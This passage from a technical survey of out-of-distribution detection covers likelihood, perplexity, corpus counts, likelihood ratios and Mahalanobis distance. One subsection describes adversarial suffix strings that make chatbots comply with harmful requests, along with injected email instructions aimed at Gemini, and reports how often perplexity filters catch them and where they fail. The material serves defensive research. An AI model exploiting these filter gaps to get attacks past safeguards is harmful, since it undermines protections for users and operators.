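3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these batches fall within it.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further away than the threshold.

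With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches when each batch held 2 images and all of them when each held 10, with about 1% false alarms. But a person who types a prompt supplies only one input. For single images, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried a score that measures how far an image's log-likelihood is above or below the average. It raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845. On celebrity faces it lowered the AUROC from 0.621 to 0.458, because many of the faces that had stood out for their low likelihood were no further from the average than many CIFAR-10 photographs.

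The test can't detect a different source that has the same average likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces and tested it on CIFAR-10, the average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR-10 images would also have rejected the faces. The same problem occurred with a PixelCNN trained on clothing and tested on pictures of letters, where the test flagged only 1% of letter batches even with 25 images in each. In the coin example, the machine that always gives 90 heads and then 10 tails has an average negative log-likelihood of 46.9 bits, the same as the real coin. Someone reading its output would notice the pattern within a few runs, but the test misses it because the total doesn't depend on the order of the flips.

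Wang and colleagues therefore predict each pixel value from those before it and check whether the errors are correlated, which they shouldn't be for familiar images. A version that uses only linear prediction reached an AUROC of 0.95 on house numbers, compared with 0.76 for the two-sided likelihood test on the same Gaussian model. Such a test would also detect the coin machine. But it assumes that unfamiliar images will leave correlated errors, and on celebrity faces it scored 0.67, below the 0.77 of plain likelihood.

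### Input complexity

Serrà and colleagues attribute these ratings to the complexity of the individual image. Among the twelve sets of images they scored with models trained on CIFAR-10, flat single-color images had the highest likelihood, followed by grayscale drawings, digits and clothes on black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest. To isolate complexity, they averaged the noise images over larger and larger blocks until each was a single flat color. The likelihood rose steadily, even though the images never looked like photographs.

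An image's complexity can be estimated by compressing it without loss and measuring the file size. For a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between PNG file size and log-likelihood was −0.96. A detector that used no model and treated larger files as more anomalous got an AUROC of 0.077 on images of house numbers, about as bad as the likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a similarly strong influence of complexity in diffusion models.

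Likelihood still contains information that file size doesn't. With Glow, likelihood gets an AUROC of 0.609 on traffic signs, whereas file size alone gets 0.356. Subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, which amounts to a likelihood ratio, raised the AUROC to 0.931 on traffic signs and 0.950 on house numbers. But with PixelCNN++, this correction lowered the AUROC on TinyImageNet, another set of varied photographs, from 0.642 to 0.589.

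This is nearly the entropy explanation applied to one image at a time. A source's outputs can't be compressed to an average length below its entropy, so the file size of a single image is a rough estimate of the entropy that the identity adds to the divergence. The blocks experiment is good evidence for both explanations because it changed only the complexity of the images.

### High density in a thin region

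Kamkari and colleagues argue that a model can give images of house numbers a high density and yet never generate them because of the images' simplicity. Simple images, on their account, occupy a region with fewer dimensions, which can have a high density but almost no volume.

They illustrate this with a three-dimensional distribution that has 99.9% of its probability in a flat sheet and 0.1% along a thread far away. The sheet is about 1 wide in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, while the thread is about 1 wide in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. The sheet therefore has 10,000 times the volume of the thread. The thread's density is about ten times as high as the sheet's, although only one sample in a thousand falls on the thread.

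This also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. Images from a source with more dimensions than the training data would fill a larger volume, so if the model gave them high density, they would make up a large share of its samples, and the model doesn't generate such images. The detector based on this account accepts an image only if both its likelihood and the estimated number of dimensions around it are high. It matched or beat the best earlier detectors built on the same kinds of model.

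This account does not explain why a model's thin region of high likelihood should lie exactly where pictures of house numbers fall. Kamkari and colleagues concede that, without a further explanation, this would look like a wild coincidence. For normalizing flows, they rely on earlier work, including *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), which shows that these models mostly learn how neighboring pixels relate to each other. Neighboring pixels are similar in nearly all real pictures, so training on photographs also raises the likelihood of house numbers.

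### Densities depend on the coordinates

A more radical objection is that a density has meaning only relative to how the data are described. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length up to one meter. If we describe the squares by side length, the density is 1 for every square, so they all look equally normal. If we describe the same squares by area, the density is 1/(2 × side), which is 50 for a square with one-centimeter sides and 0.5 for one with one-meter sides, so the smaller square looks a hundred times more normal.

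Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for any continuous set of scores over the possible inputs, all above some positive minimum, a reversible change of coordinates can make every input's density equal its score. A change of coordinates can also make the density uniform. Every input is then exactly typical, so the typicality test cannot tell them apart. Both results hold even for a perfect model with unlimited data.

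The proof shows that a density can be a good detector only relative to a choice of coordinates, and people seldom justify that choice. The proof is less useful for explaining the 2018 result. The experiments all used ordinary pixel values, which weren't chosen to make house numbers hard to detect, and the theorem doesn't predict that simple images will receive higher densities in those coordinates.

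### Whether a better model would have caught it

The identity is always true, but it doesn't explain why the divergence was so small. The divergence would have had to be more than 1.075 bits per dimension higher for house numbers to look less likely than photographs on average. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a correct model would have had a divergence that large, and they blame poor estimation for the failure. If no house number could come from the CIFAR-10 source, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, and the divergence would be infinite.

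The dispute therefore depends on whether the two sources overlap. Le Lan and Dinh point out that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes every picture possible, so the divergence need not be infinite. The coin example supports them, since the real coin can produce 100 straight heads and a perfect model still fails. I expect few people would call the overlap between photographs and house numbers large, so poor estimation probably contributes there.

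In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) note that flows usually map images onto a single Gaussian cluster, though real data often form several. They trained a small flow on points from two clusters and tested it on points between them. With a single Gaussian, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for points from the clusters and −4.87 for points between them, a narrow gap. With two Gaussians, the average for points between the clusters fell to −40.11. The likelihood of these unfamiliar points thus depended heavily on how many Gaussians the flow used.

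A better fit to the training data does not reliably give a better detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained flows mostly do better than fully trained ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centered at 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centered at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model, centered at 0, has an AUROC of 0.86. A model centered far to the left of all the data fits very poorly, but it reaches 0.92 because it ranks points further to the right as more anomalous. It does better only because its center happens to be wrong in the direction away from the unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar sources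 matter.

### What carries over to text

A language model assigns probabilities to discrete strings, so they don't need to be multiplied by a volume. The coordinate argument does not apply, because renumbering the vocabulary leaves every string's probability unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, but they consider choices such as tokenization similarly arbitrary. For example, a system that converts all text to lower case adds together the probabilities of "Turkey" and "turkey", while a system that keeps capitals counts them separately.

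The geometric argument also fails for strings. A model can assign enormous density to a region it almost never samples, but a string with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand samples. High-probability strings can be collectively rare only if there are few of them, as with the all-heads run.

The paradox also occurs where neither argument applies. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiment assigns a probability to each possible color value, as a language model does to each token, and it too rated house numbers as more likely than photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state the entropy identity for both discrete and continuous data, so it applies to text unchanged. Complexity also carries over to text, where Serrà and colleagues suggest that other lossless compressors could estimate it, as PNG does for images.

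For text, the identity implies that a narrow, formulaic source can have a lower perplexity than the varied text a model was trained on. For example, a log file from an unfamiliar machine might repeat one line thousands of times, changing only the time stamp. The model can copy most of each line from the one before, so the perplexity is low even if the training data contained nothing like the file. The effect also occurs in less extreme cases. One news summarizer had a lower perplexity on articles from other sources than on articles from the source it was trained on.

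The typical set is also well defined for text, but a two-sided test on single prompts has an added difficulty because ordinary prompts, such as poems, computer code, legal boilerplate and chat, differ widely in perplexity. The test must therefore accept a wide range of perplexities, and more unfamiliar text can fall within that range.

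## Perplexity as a test of text prompts

The entropy identity implies that perplexity combines how badly a model fits a kind of text with how unpredictable that text is in itself. The identity doesn't show how much this matters for real prompts. If most prompts were about equally unpredictable, perplexity would still rank them by familiarity. Researchers can check whether it does for a few models whose training data is public.

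### Perplexity against counts in an open corpus

The best evidence for perplexity comes from OLMo, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models can still separate true statements from false ones when the wording is unlike their training data. Most of the models they studied have private training data, so they used perplexity as a proxy for unfamiliarity and tested it on OLMo.

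They took short statements on topics such as cities and animals and altered them in several ways. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. For each version of the dataset they computed the average perplexity under OLMo 7B Instruct. They also looked up every run of six tokens in Dolma and gave a statement s with m such runs the score

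familiarity(s) = log( (1/m) · Σ c(gᵢ) )

where c(gᵢ) is the number of times that run gᵢ occurs in the corpus. Versions with rarer runs had higher perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

That figure comes from 12 averages, one per version, not from single statements. With so few points, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.91 to −0.19. Haller and colleagues also list averages for the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and these give a correlation of about −0.59. The MMLU perplexities come from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that was not trained on Dolma. Individual subjects can be far off the trend. Questions on formal logic and on moral scenarios have similar perplexities, 12.3 and 13.3, but their familiarity scores are 3.4 and 11.8. If the logarithm is natural, the average counts differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

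Some of this scatter may come from how the score combines the counts. It averages them before taking the logarithm, so one stock phrase can outweigh everything else. Suppose a statement has 20 runs, of which 19 never occur in the corpus and one occurs a million times, giving an average count of 50,000. A statement whose 20 runs each occur a thousand times has an average of 1,000, so it ranks as less familiar.

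### Familiar wording and usable knowledge

The main experiment used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations at the last token of a statement and predict whether the statement is true. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, so a weak result can't be explained by the probe having seen only clean sentences. They also tested the model without a probe, by asking it whether each statement was correct and comparing the probabilities of the two answers.

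On the unaltered statements, all three methods ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC fell as the average perplexity rose. Most of the ten models showed this decline, which was steepest for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, and nearly absent for Google's Gemma 3 4B. When Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis for OLMo with corpus counts in place of perplexity, they still found the decline.

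Translation was an exception, because it barely changed the statements' perplexity but reduced the probes' performance more than perplexity would predict. A perplexity test would have classified the French and Spanish versions as familiar text, which they probably were, but would not have detected that the model's knowledge had become harder to read out.

The comparison between subjects was also evidence against perplexity as a test. The probe's performance fell sharply when US history questions were slightly altered, even though their original average perplexity was only 6.3. It fell little on electrical engineering questions, which originally averaged 19.3. Question length probably explains part of this, because most tokens in a long question have plenty of context, which makes them easier to predict. The five subjects with by far the longest questions all have perplexities below 9, compared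 with an average of 12 across all subjects.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the perplexities of individual example texts, computed with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A text made up of repetitions and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexities. A well-formed text that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

### What searching the corpus can settle

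Haller and colleagues got their counts from *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a search engine for training data built on a suffix array. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the range it searches, and the distance between them gives the count. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 halvings, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

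A search of this kind shows whether an exact string occurs in the corpus, how often, and what follows it. It can confirm that a particular name is absent, if the name is spelled correctly. But it usually matches only a short context. For the typical token in held-out documents from the Pile, only about the six preceding tokens appeared as a sequence anywhere in the training portion. For more than half of all tokens, the longest matching context was always followed by the same token in the corpus, and that token was the correct next token in 75% of these cases.

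A count of zero is no proof that the data leave a continuation open. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by retraining models:

1. They trained a model from scratch and collected 50-token passages from its training data whose second half it reproduced exactly when given the first half.
2. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data.
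3. They trained a new model on what remained and gave it the same first halves.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Some of these had near-duplicates in the corpus, some overlapped with shorter passages that the filter had left in, and others followed a simple pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. An exact search would have found no matches for any of the deleted passages, including the 40% that the model could still complete.

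Computer code has a more common version of the same problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that *OLMoTrace* often fails to find the source of a snippet after someone renames its variables. Each new name interrupts the matching text, leaving only short pieces that appear in many files.

High counts can mislead too. In a question about when the Dock Hill miners' strike began, most of the short phrases are common English, and only those containing the invented name are missing from the training data. Averaging the counts over all the phrases hides these gaps. Even a long, relevant match shows only that the words appeared in the training data. *OLMoTrace* warns users not to treat the documents it retrieves as causes of the model's output or as evidence for it.

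### Perplexity filters on chatbot prompts

Perplexity can be computed without access to the training corpus, so it is attractive as a quick check on incoming prompts. In 2023, researchers showed that an optimization program could find seemingly nonsensical strings that made chatbots comply with harmful requests when added to them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) then tested whether perplexity could detect these strings in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

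The simpler filter averages the negative log-probability over the whole prompt and flags the prompt if that average exceeds a threshold. The windowed filter cuts the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags it if the average for any chunk exceeds a threshold. Windows help because an average over a long text dilutes a short anomaly. Suppose a document has 180 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3 and 20 corrupted ones with an average of 9. The average for the whole document is 3.6, which is a perplexity of 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. A window that covers only corrupted tokens has a perplexity of about 8,100.

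Jain and colleagues used AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, as their standard for normal text. They set each filter's threshold at the highest value found in the list, so that none of these requests would trigger the filter without a nonsense string attached. Across five chatbots of that time, both filters caught every prompt with a nonsense string, except for about 1% of the prompts for one chatbot, which passed the whole-prompt filter.

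On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6% of prompts on average and the windowed filter flagged 9%. The windowed rate ranged from about 2% to 16%, depending on which chatbot supplied the probabilities. Windowed filters tend to raise more false alarms because each chunk is another chance to cross the threshold. If one ordinary chunk in 200 crossed it, and chunks were independent, a prompt with 20 chunks would have about a 10% chance of being flagged.

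Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to refuse about one harmless prompt in ten and suggested passing flagged prompts on to other checks. The case for further checks is stronger when few prompts contain nonsense strings. If one prompt in a thousand did, only about 1% of the prompts flagged by the windowed filter would contain one.

Google met the same difficulty when testing defenses for its Gemini models against instructions that outsiders plant in emails. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary content such as code, web addresses and mathematics may have high perplexity, and they doubt that any single threshold or window size suits every topic. On email, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages caught 68% of the unreadable strings aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a test of different window sizes,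 20 tokens worked best and caught about 90% at the same false-alarm rate. These rates are for email, and the same threshold could flag far more than 1% of harmless messages full of code.

Even a better-trained model would assign high perplexity to some familiar kinds of text, such as the addresses of YouTube videos. Each address ends in 11 characters from an alphabet of 64. If YouTube picks them at random, the characters in a new address take 66 bits to encode, even for a model that has seen a billion other addresses. The high perplexity comes from aleatoric uncertainty.

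A low perplexity is no assurance of safety either, since fluent harmful text is not unusual text.

### Dividing by a background model

Every model predicts a repeated line well and a random web address poorly, which suggests comparing two models on the same text. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this idea in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) while working on a program that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments.

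They treat an input x as a mixture of background x_B, which is common to many sources, and content x_S, which is characteristic of the reference set. For text, the background might be frequent words such as "the" and "of". If the two are independent, the likelihood is a product, p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S), and the background can dominate it. Ren and colleagues therefore train one model, p_ref, on the reference set and another, p_bg, to capture only the background. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

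LLR(x) = log p_ref(x) − log p_bg(x)

= [ log p_ref(x_B) − log p_bg(x_B) ] + [ log p_ref(x_S) − log p_bg(x_S) ]

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is zero and only the content term remains. For a language model, the score is a sum over tokens. Suppose a model trained on legal documents and a general model both give the token "the" a probability of 0.3. That token adds log 1 = 0 to the score. If the legal model then gives "plaintiff" 0.02 and the general model gives it 0.001, that token adds log 20, or about 3.

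Nobody needs to sort the tokens into background and content for the ratio to be useful. For any source Q, each model's average negative log-likelihood is H(Q) plus that model's divergence from Q. Subtracting one from the other removes H(Q) altogether:

E[ LLR(x) ] = KL(Q ‖ p_bg) − KL(Q ‖ p_ref), averaging over x from Q

The score now depends on which of the two models fits the source better, and by how much, rather than on how unpredictable the source is.

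The result then depends heavily on the choice of background model. In the example of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a fair coin would be a useless background model. It gives every run of 100 tosses the same probability, so the detector still rates 100 straight heads as the most normal run. With a two-headed coin as background, the detector flags only 100 straight heads and accepts every other run, including those from a fair coin.

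### Results on images and DNA

To make their background model, Ren and colleagues randomly replaced some of the pixels or DNA letters in the reference data, usually 10% to 20%, and trained a model of the same design on the result. The replacements destroy most of the content but roughly preserve overall statistics, such as the amount of black in a picture.

With a PixelCNN++ trained on pictures of clothing, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.089 for detecting handwritten digits. Likelihood tended to rise with the number of black pixels in a picture (correlation 0.85), and pictures of digits are mostly black. Using the ratio instead raised the AUROC to 0.994, and raised it from 0.095 to 0.93 for CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers.

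The DNA experiment is closer to language, because DNA is a sequence of discrete symbols and the model predicts each letter from those before it. The reference set contained ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test used classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood barely separated the new classes from the known ones, with an AUROC of 0.626. Likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a class is new. The ratio reached 0.755, higher than every other method tested but well below the results on pictures. New classes are often closely related to known ones, and the ratio detected more distant classes more easily.

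Both models have to capture the background equally well, as Serrà and colleagues point out. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook introduction, adds that someone must first work out what the background statistics of the data are and then train a model for them. Ren and colleagues chose the rate of damage with the help of other unfamiliar examples, which an operator may not have. (Relative Mahalanobis distance applies a similar correction to distances between embeddings.)

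### A fine-tuned model and its pretrained parent

A background model often already exists for a language model, because developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a narrower collection of text, and the pretrained model can serve as the background. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, first posted in 2024, trace the idea through two earlier studies. In 2020, Gangal and colleagues compared two small language models, one of them trained on random combinations of words. In 2022, Jin and colleagues used GPT-2 and a fine-tuned copy of it as a baseline, which their own method outperformed.

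Zhang, Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned on the familiar texts alone and divided the pretrained model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's, so that high values mark unusual text. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
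| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Requests for weather or restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 in the top row results from differences in text length. Each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so a single sentence is almost always more probable than a long post, regardless of topic. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it would not give short texts this advantage. The jump from 0.008 to 1.000 is therefore a poor measure of how much the ratio would improve on perplexity.

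Spam text messages are the clearest failure, and the 13-billion-parameter model did even worse on them, at 0.810. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose, so their messages don't resemble the natural language that the pretrained model is supposed to represent. In the formula, both models are far from the source of these messages, and the difference between two large divergences need not favor either model.

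The ratio also failed on many short questions. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.13 for telling general yes-or-no questions from mathematics problems. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the questions being short, but a lack of information would push the AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.13 is far below that. Another possible reason is that developers often fine-tune a chat model only on the answers in their data. Such a model has never learned which questions are typical of its domain, so the derivation does not apply to it.

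Their remedy is to compute the ratio for the fine-tuned model's answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath began calculating the percentage of states that have them. The ratio for the answer alone had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.99 across six pairings of a specialized model with a set of outside questions. A variant that scored the answer given the question was much less stable. Its AUROC on everyday questions about the physical world was 0.988 with the mathematics model and 0.005 with a model fine-tuned on law.

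### Why the ratio tests for the fine-tuning domain

When the background is the pretrained parent, the score measures whether fine-tuning made a text more or less probable, so it tests whether the text belongs to the fine-tuning domain. A legal model should flag a cooking recipe, even if its parent was trained on thousands of recipes. It should accept a well-drafted question about a made-up court case, because fine-tuning on legal documents makes legal language more probable whether or not the case is real. This is the right test for an operator who wants to send legal questions to the legal model and everything else to a general one, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues propose.

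The method cannot test whether a text lies outside the pretraining data, because it assumes that no relevant text does. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues argue that the base model was trained on so much text that it can represent all human language. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) criticize such ratios for assuming that the base model covers all anomalies.

Testing whether a prompt falls outside the pretraining data would require moving the pretrained model to the other side of the ratio, as p_ref, and using a broader model as the background. Ideally, the background would model all the text that people might type, including the kinds that the corpus lacks. Nobody has such a model, because a developer who had a sample of the missing text would normally add it to the training data. Another company's model is a poor substitute because it probably learned from much of the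 same web text, and the effect of anything missing from both corpora would cancel in the ratio.

The substitutes that need no further text also have problems. A general-purpose compressor, which Serrà and colleagues suggest for text, can correct for repetition, but it captures so little of the structure of language that the ratio would mostly reflect how much better the model is at ordinary English. Ren and colleagues' method would require training on a damaged copy of the pretraining corpus. It is fairly clear what the damage should remove from a collection of bacterial DNA or pictures of clothing. This is less clear for a web corpus, which contains typos, tables, source code and poems, because a pattern that is background in one of them can be content in another.

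## Embedding distance in a summarizer and a translator

A likelihood ratio still depends on the probabilities that a model gives to words. To compute those probabilities, the model first turns the text into vectors, and a detector can work with the vectors instead. If the vector for a new text is far from the vectors for a set of reference texts, the new text probably differs from them in some way. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this idea at Google on a summarizer and a translator. (Jie Ren had also led the work on likelihood ratios.)

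The summarizer was PEGASUS, a pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. They then tested it on news articles from other publishers, stories from Reddit, forum conversations and casual dialogues. They trained the English-to-French translator on WMT15, a large collection of sentence pairs. Its tests included legal, medical and technical texts, the Koran, subtitles and Reddit comments.

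The summarizer's reference set is the BBC articles used to fine-tune it. The translator's reference set is a sample of WMT15, the only data it was trained on.

The obvious score to compare against is the perplexity of the output, rather than of the prompt. It is averaged over the tokens the model writes, each predicted from the source text and the output so far. It measures how predictable the output is under the model, not whether it fits the article. When the summarizer received a story about a man who fled the police in Kansas City by jumping into a creek in his underwear, it wrote "All images are copyrighted," which Ren and colleagues describe as a common failure on CNN articles. A stock phrase like that could easily have a low perplexity.

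### From a text to a distance

The method has four steps:

1. Run the text through the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, and average the final vectors of its L tokens: z = (1/L) · Σ h_i.
2. Do the same for the reference texts. Compute the mean μ of their vectors and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Together, μ and Σ define a Gaussian.
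3. Compute the new text's Mahalanobis distance from the reference set: MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Fit a second Gaussian to a broad background collection, compute the distance MD₀(z) from it, and subtract: RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

The last quantity is the relative Mahalanobis distance. The distances here are squared. A positive value suggests that the text is out of distribution, and a negative value suggests that it resembles the reference set. The background was web pages for the summarizer and sentences from the web for the translator.

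The same steps work on outputs, using vectors from the decoder, the part of the model that generates text. For the summarizer's reference Gaussian, the researchers used the summaries that came with the BBC articles, and for the background they used the model's own summaries of web pages. They therefore didn't need to find good summaries of web pages, and the background included the kind of flawed summary that the model produces for unfamiliar documents.

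Subtracting the background has the same purpose as in a likelihood ratio. The negative log-density of a Gaussian is half the Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the relative distance is, up to constants, a log-likelihood ratio between two Gaussians.

### An example in two dimensions

The translator's vectors have 512 coordinates, but two are enough to show how the score behaves. Suppose BBC articles have a mean of (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and web pages have a mean of (0, 4), with a variance of 4 in both. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the distance from a mean is the squared difference in each coordinate divided by that coordinate's variance, summed over the coordinates. An unusual BBC article at (6, 0) is 6²/4 + 0²/1 = 9 from the BBC mean and 6²/4 + 4²/4 = 13 from the web mean.

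| Text | Position | Distance from BBC articles | Distance from web pages | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BBC article | (2, 0) | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Unusual BBC article | (6, 0) | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| CNN article | (0, 2) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The plain distance ranks the unusual BBC article as more anomalous than the CNN article. The relative distance gives the unusual BBC article the same score as the ordinary one, because the first coordinate varies in the same way in both collections and cancels out.

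The subtraction can also hide a real difference. A text at (0, −3) is three standard deviations from the BBC mean, which gives a distance of 9. Its distance from the web mean is 12.25, so its relative distance is −3.25 and it is classified as normal. This happens because the text differs from BBC articles in the direction away from the web pages.

### Results for the summarizer

These are the AUROCs for telling each collection from held-out BBC articles:

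| Text | Output perplexity | Plain distance, inputs | Relative distance, inputs | Relative distance, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

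On CNN and Daily Mail articles, output perplexity did worse than guessing because the model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The relative distance separated the two groups of articles well, particularly on outputs, and was almost perfect on dialogues.

Ren and colleagues suggest that outputs work better here because a bad summary, such as one that repeats itself, looks very different from a human-written one. However, the model has to write the summary first. In a later test, Hofmann and colleagues needed about 35 seconds to generate summaries for a batch of 32 texts, but only 0.03 seconds to encode the texts. A detector that works on inputs can reject an article before the model does most of the computing.

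### The legal texts

The relative distance also worked on most of the translator's test collections. The table gives AUROCs for output perplexity and for relative distance on inputs. The fourth column is the share of a collection's distinct words that also occur in a sample of the training data. The last is BLEURT, an automatic score for translation quality (higher is better).

| Text | Output perplexity | Relative distance | Words shared with training sample | Translation quality |
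|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out WMT15 sentences | – | – | 45.4% | 0.674 |
| Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.389 | 48.8% | 0.781 |
| News from 2014 | 0.570 | 0.798 | 39.0% | 0.731 |
| Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.840 | 33.5% | 0.643 |
| Technical texts | 0.343 | 0.959 | 35.9% | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.943 | 31.4% | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.969 | 38.6% | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.957 | 32.6% | 0.491 |

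Every method missed the legal texts; the best AUROC was 0.511, for the plain distance on inputs. Ren and colleagues point to the overlap in wording. The legal texts shared more of their words with the training sample than held-out WMT15 sentences did. (The shares are all below half because the sample contained only 1,000 examples.) For sequences of up to four words, only the held-out sentences had more overlap than the legal texts.

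Shared words can't be the whole explanation, because subtitles and the 2014 news share almost the same proportion of their words with the training sample, yet the relative distance detects subtitles far more easily. The background also matters. The plain distance hardly separates legal texts from held-out sentences, so the relative distance's AUROC of 0.389 is probably due to legal texts being farther from web text, like the example text at (0, −3). When Ren and colleagues replaced the background with sentences from another web collection, the AUROC on legal texts fell further, to 0.269, although most other results changed little.

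The translator handled the legal texts better than any other collection, including the held-out sentences. The legal texts were out-of-distribution only in the sense that they came from a different source than WMT15. If the term instead means text that the training data did not prepare the model for, the detectors were right not to flag them.

Unfamiliar text usually leads to worse output. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) tested translation, summarization and question answering on text from other collections, text in the wrong language and text with its words shuffled. Output quality was significantly worse in every case. The plain Mahalanobis distance was usually the best detector, and it often beat methods that combine several models. Some of those combined methods did worse than guessing when a translator that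 expected English received French.

### Answering only when the score is good

An operator may not care where a text came from, as long as the model handles it well. For this case, Ren and colleagues describe selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of the output and shows it if the predicted quality is high. Otherwise the system abstains, for example by hiding a summary or turning off the summarize button.

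To test this, they paid people to rate 100 of the model's summaries from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5, with three raters per summary. Rescaled so that the maximum is 1, the average ratings were 0.698 for BBC articles, 0.624 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.450 for Reddit stories and 0.376 for dialogues. The CNN and Daily Mail articles were easy to detect, but the model summarized them almost as well as BBC articles, so a detector that rejected them all would throw away many usable summaries.

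The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score predicts the ratings. This is the share of pairs of summaries that the score and the ratings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means that they always agree, and 0 means that the score predicts the order no better than chance.

| Score | BBC articles | Dialogues | All four collections |
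|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, outputs | 0.053 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Perplexity has some value on BBC articles but almost none on dialogues. The relative distance is nearly useless on BBC articles and does best when all the collections are mixed. Much of its predictive value therefore comes from separating collections whose summaries differ in quality. The summarizer's figures for individual collections are rough, since each collection has only 100 rated summaries. The pattern is even clearer in translation, where the relative distance on inputs had a τ between −0.07 and 0.20 within each collection.

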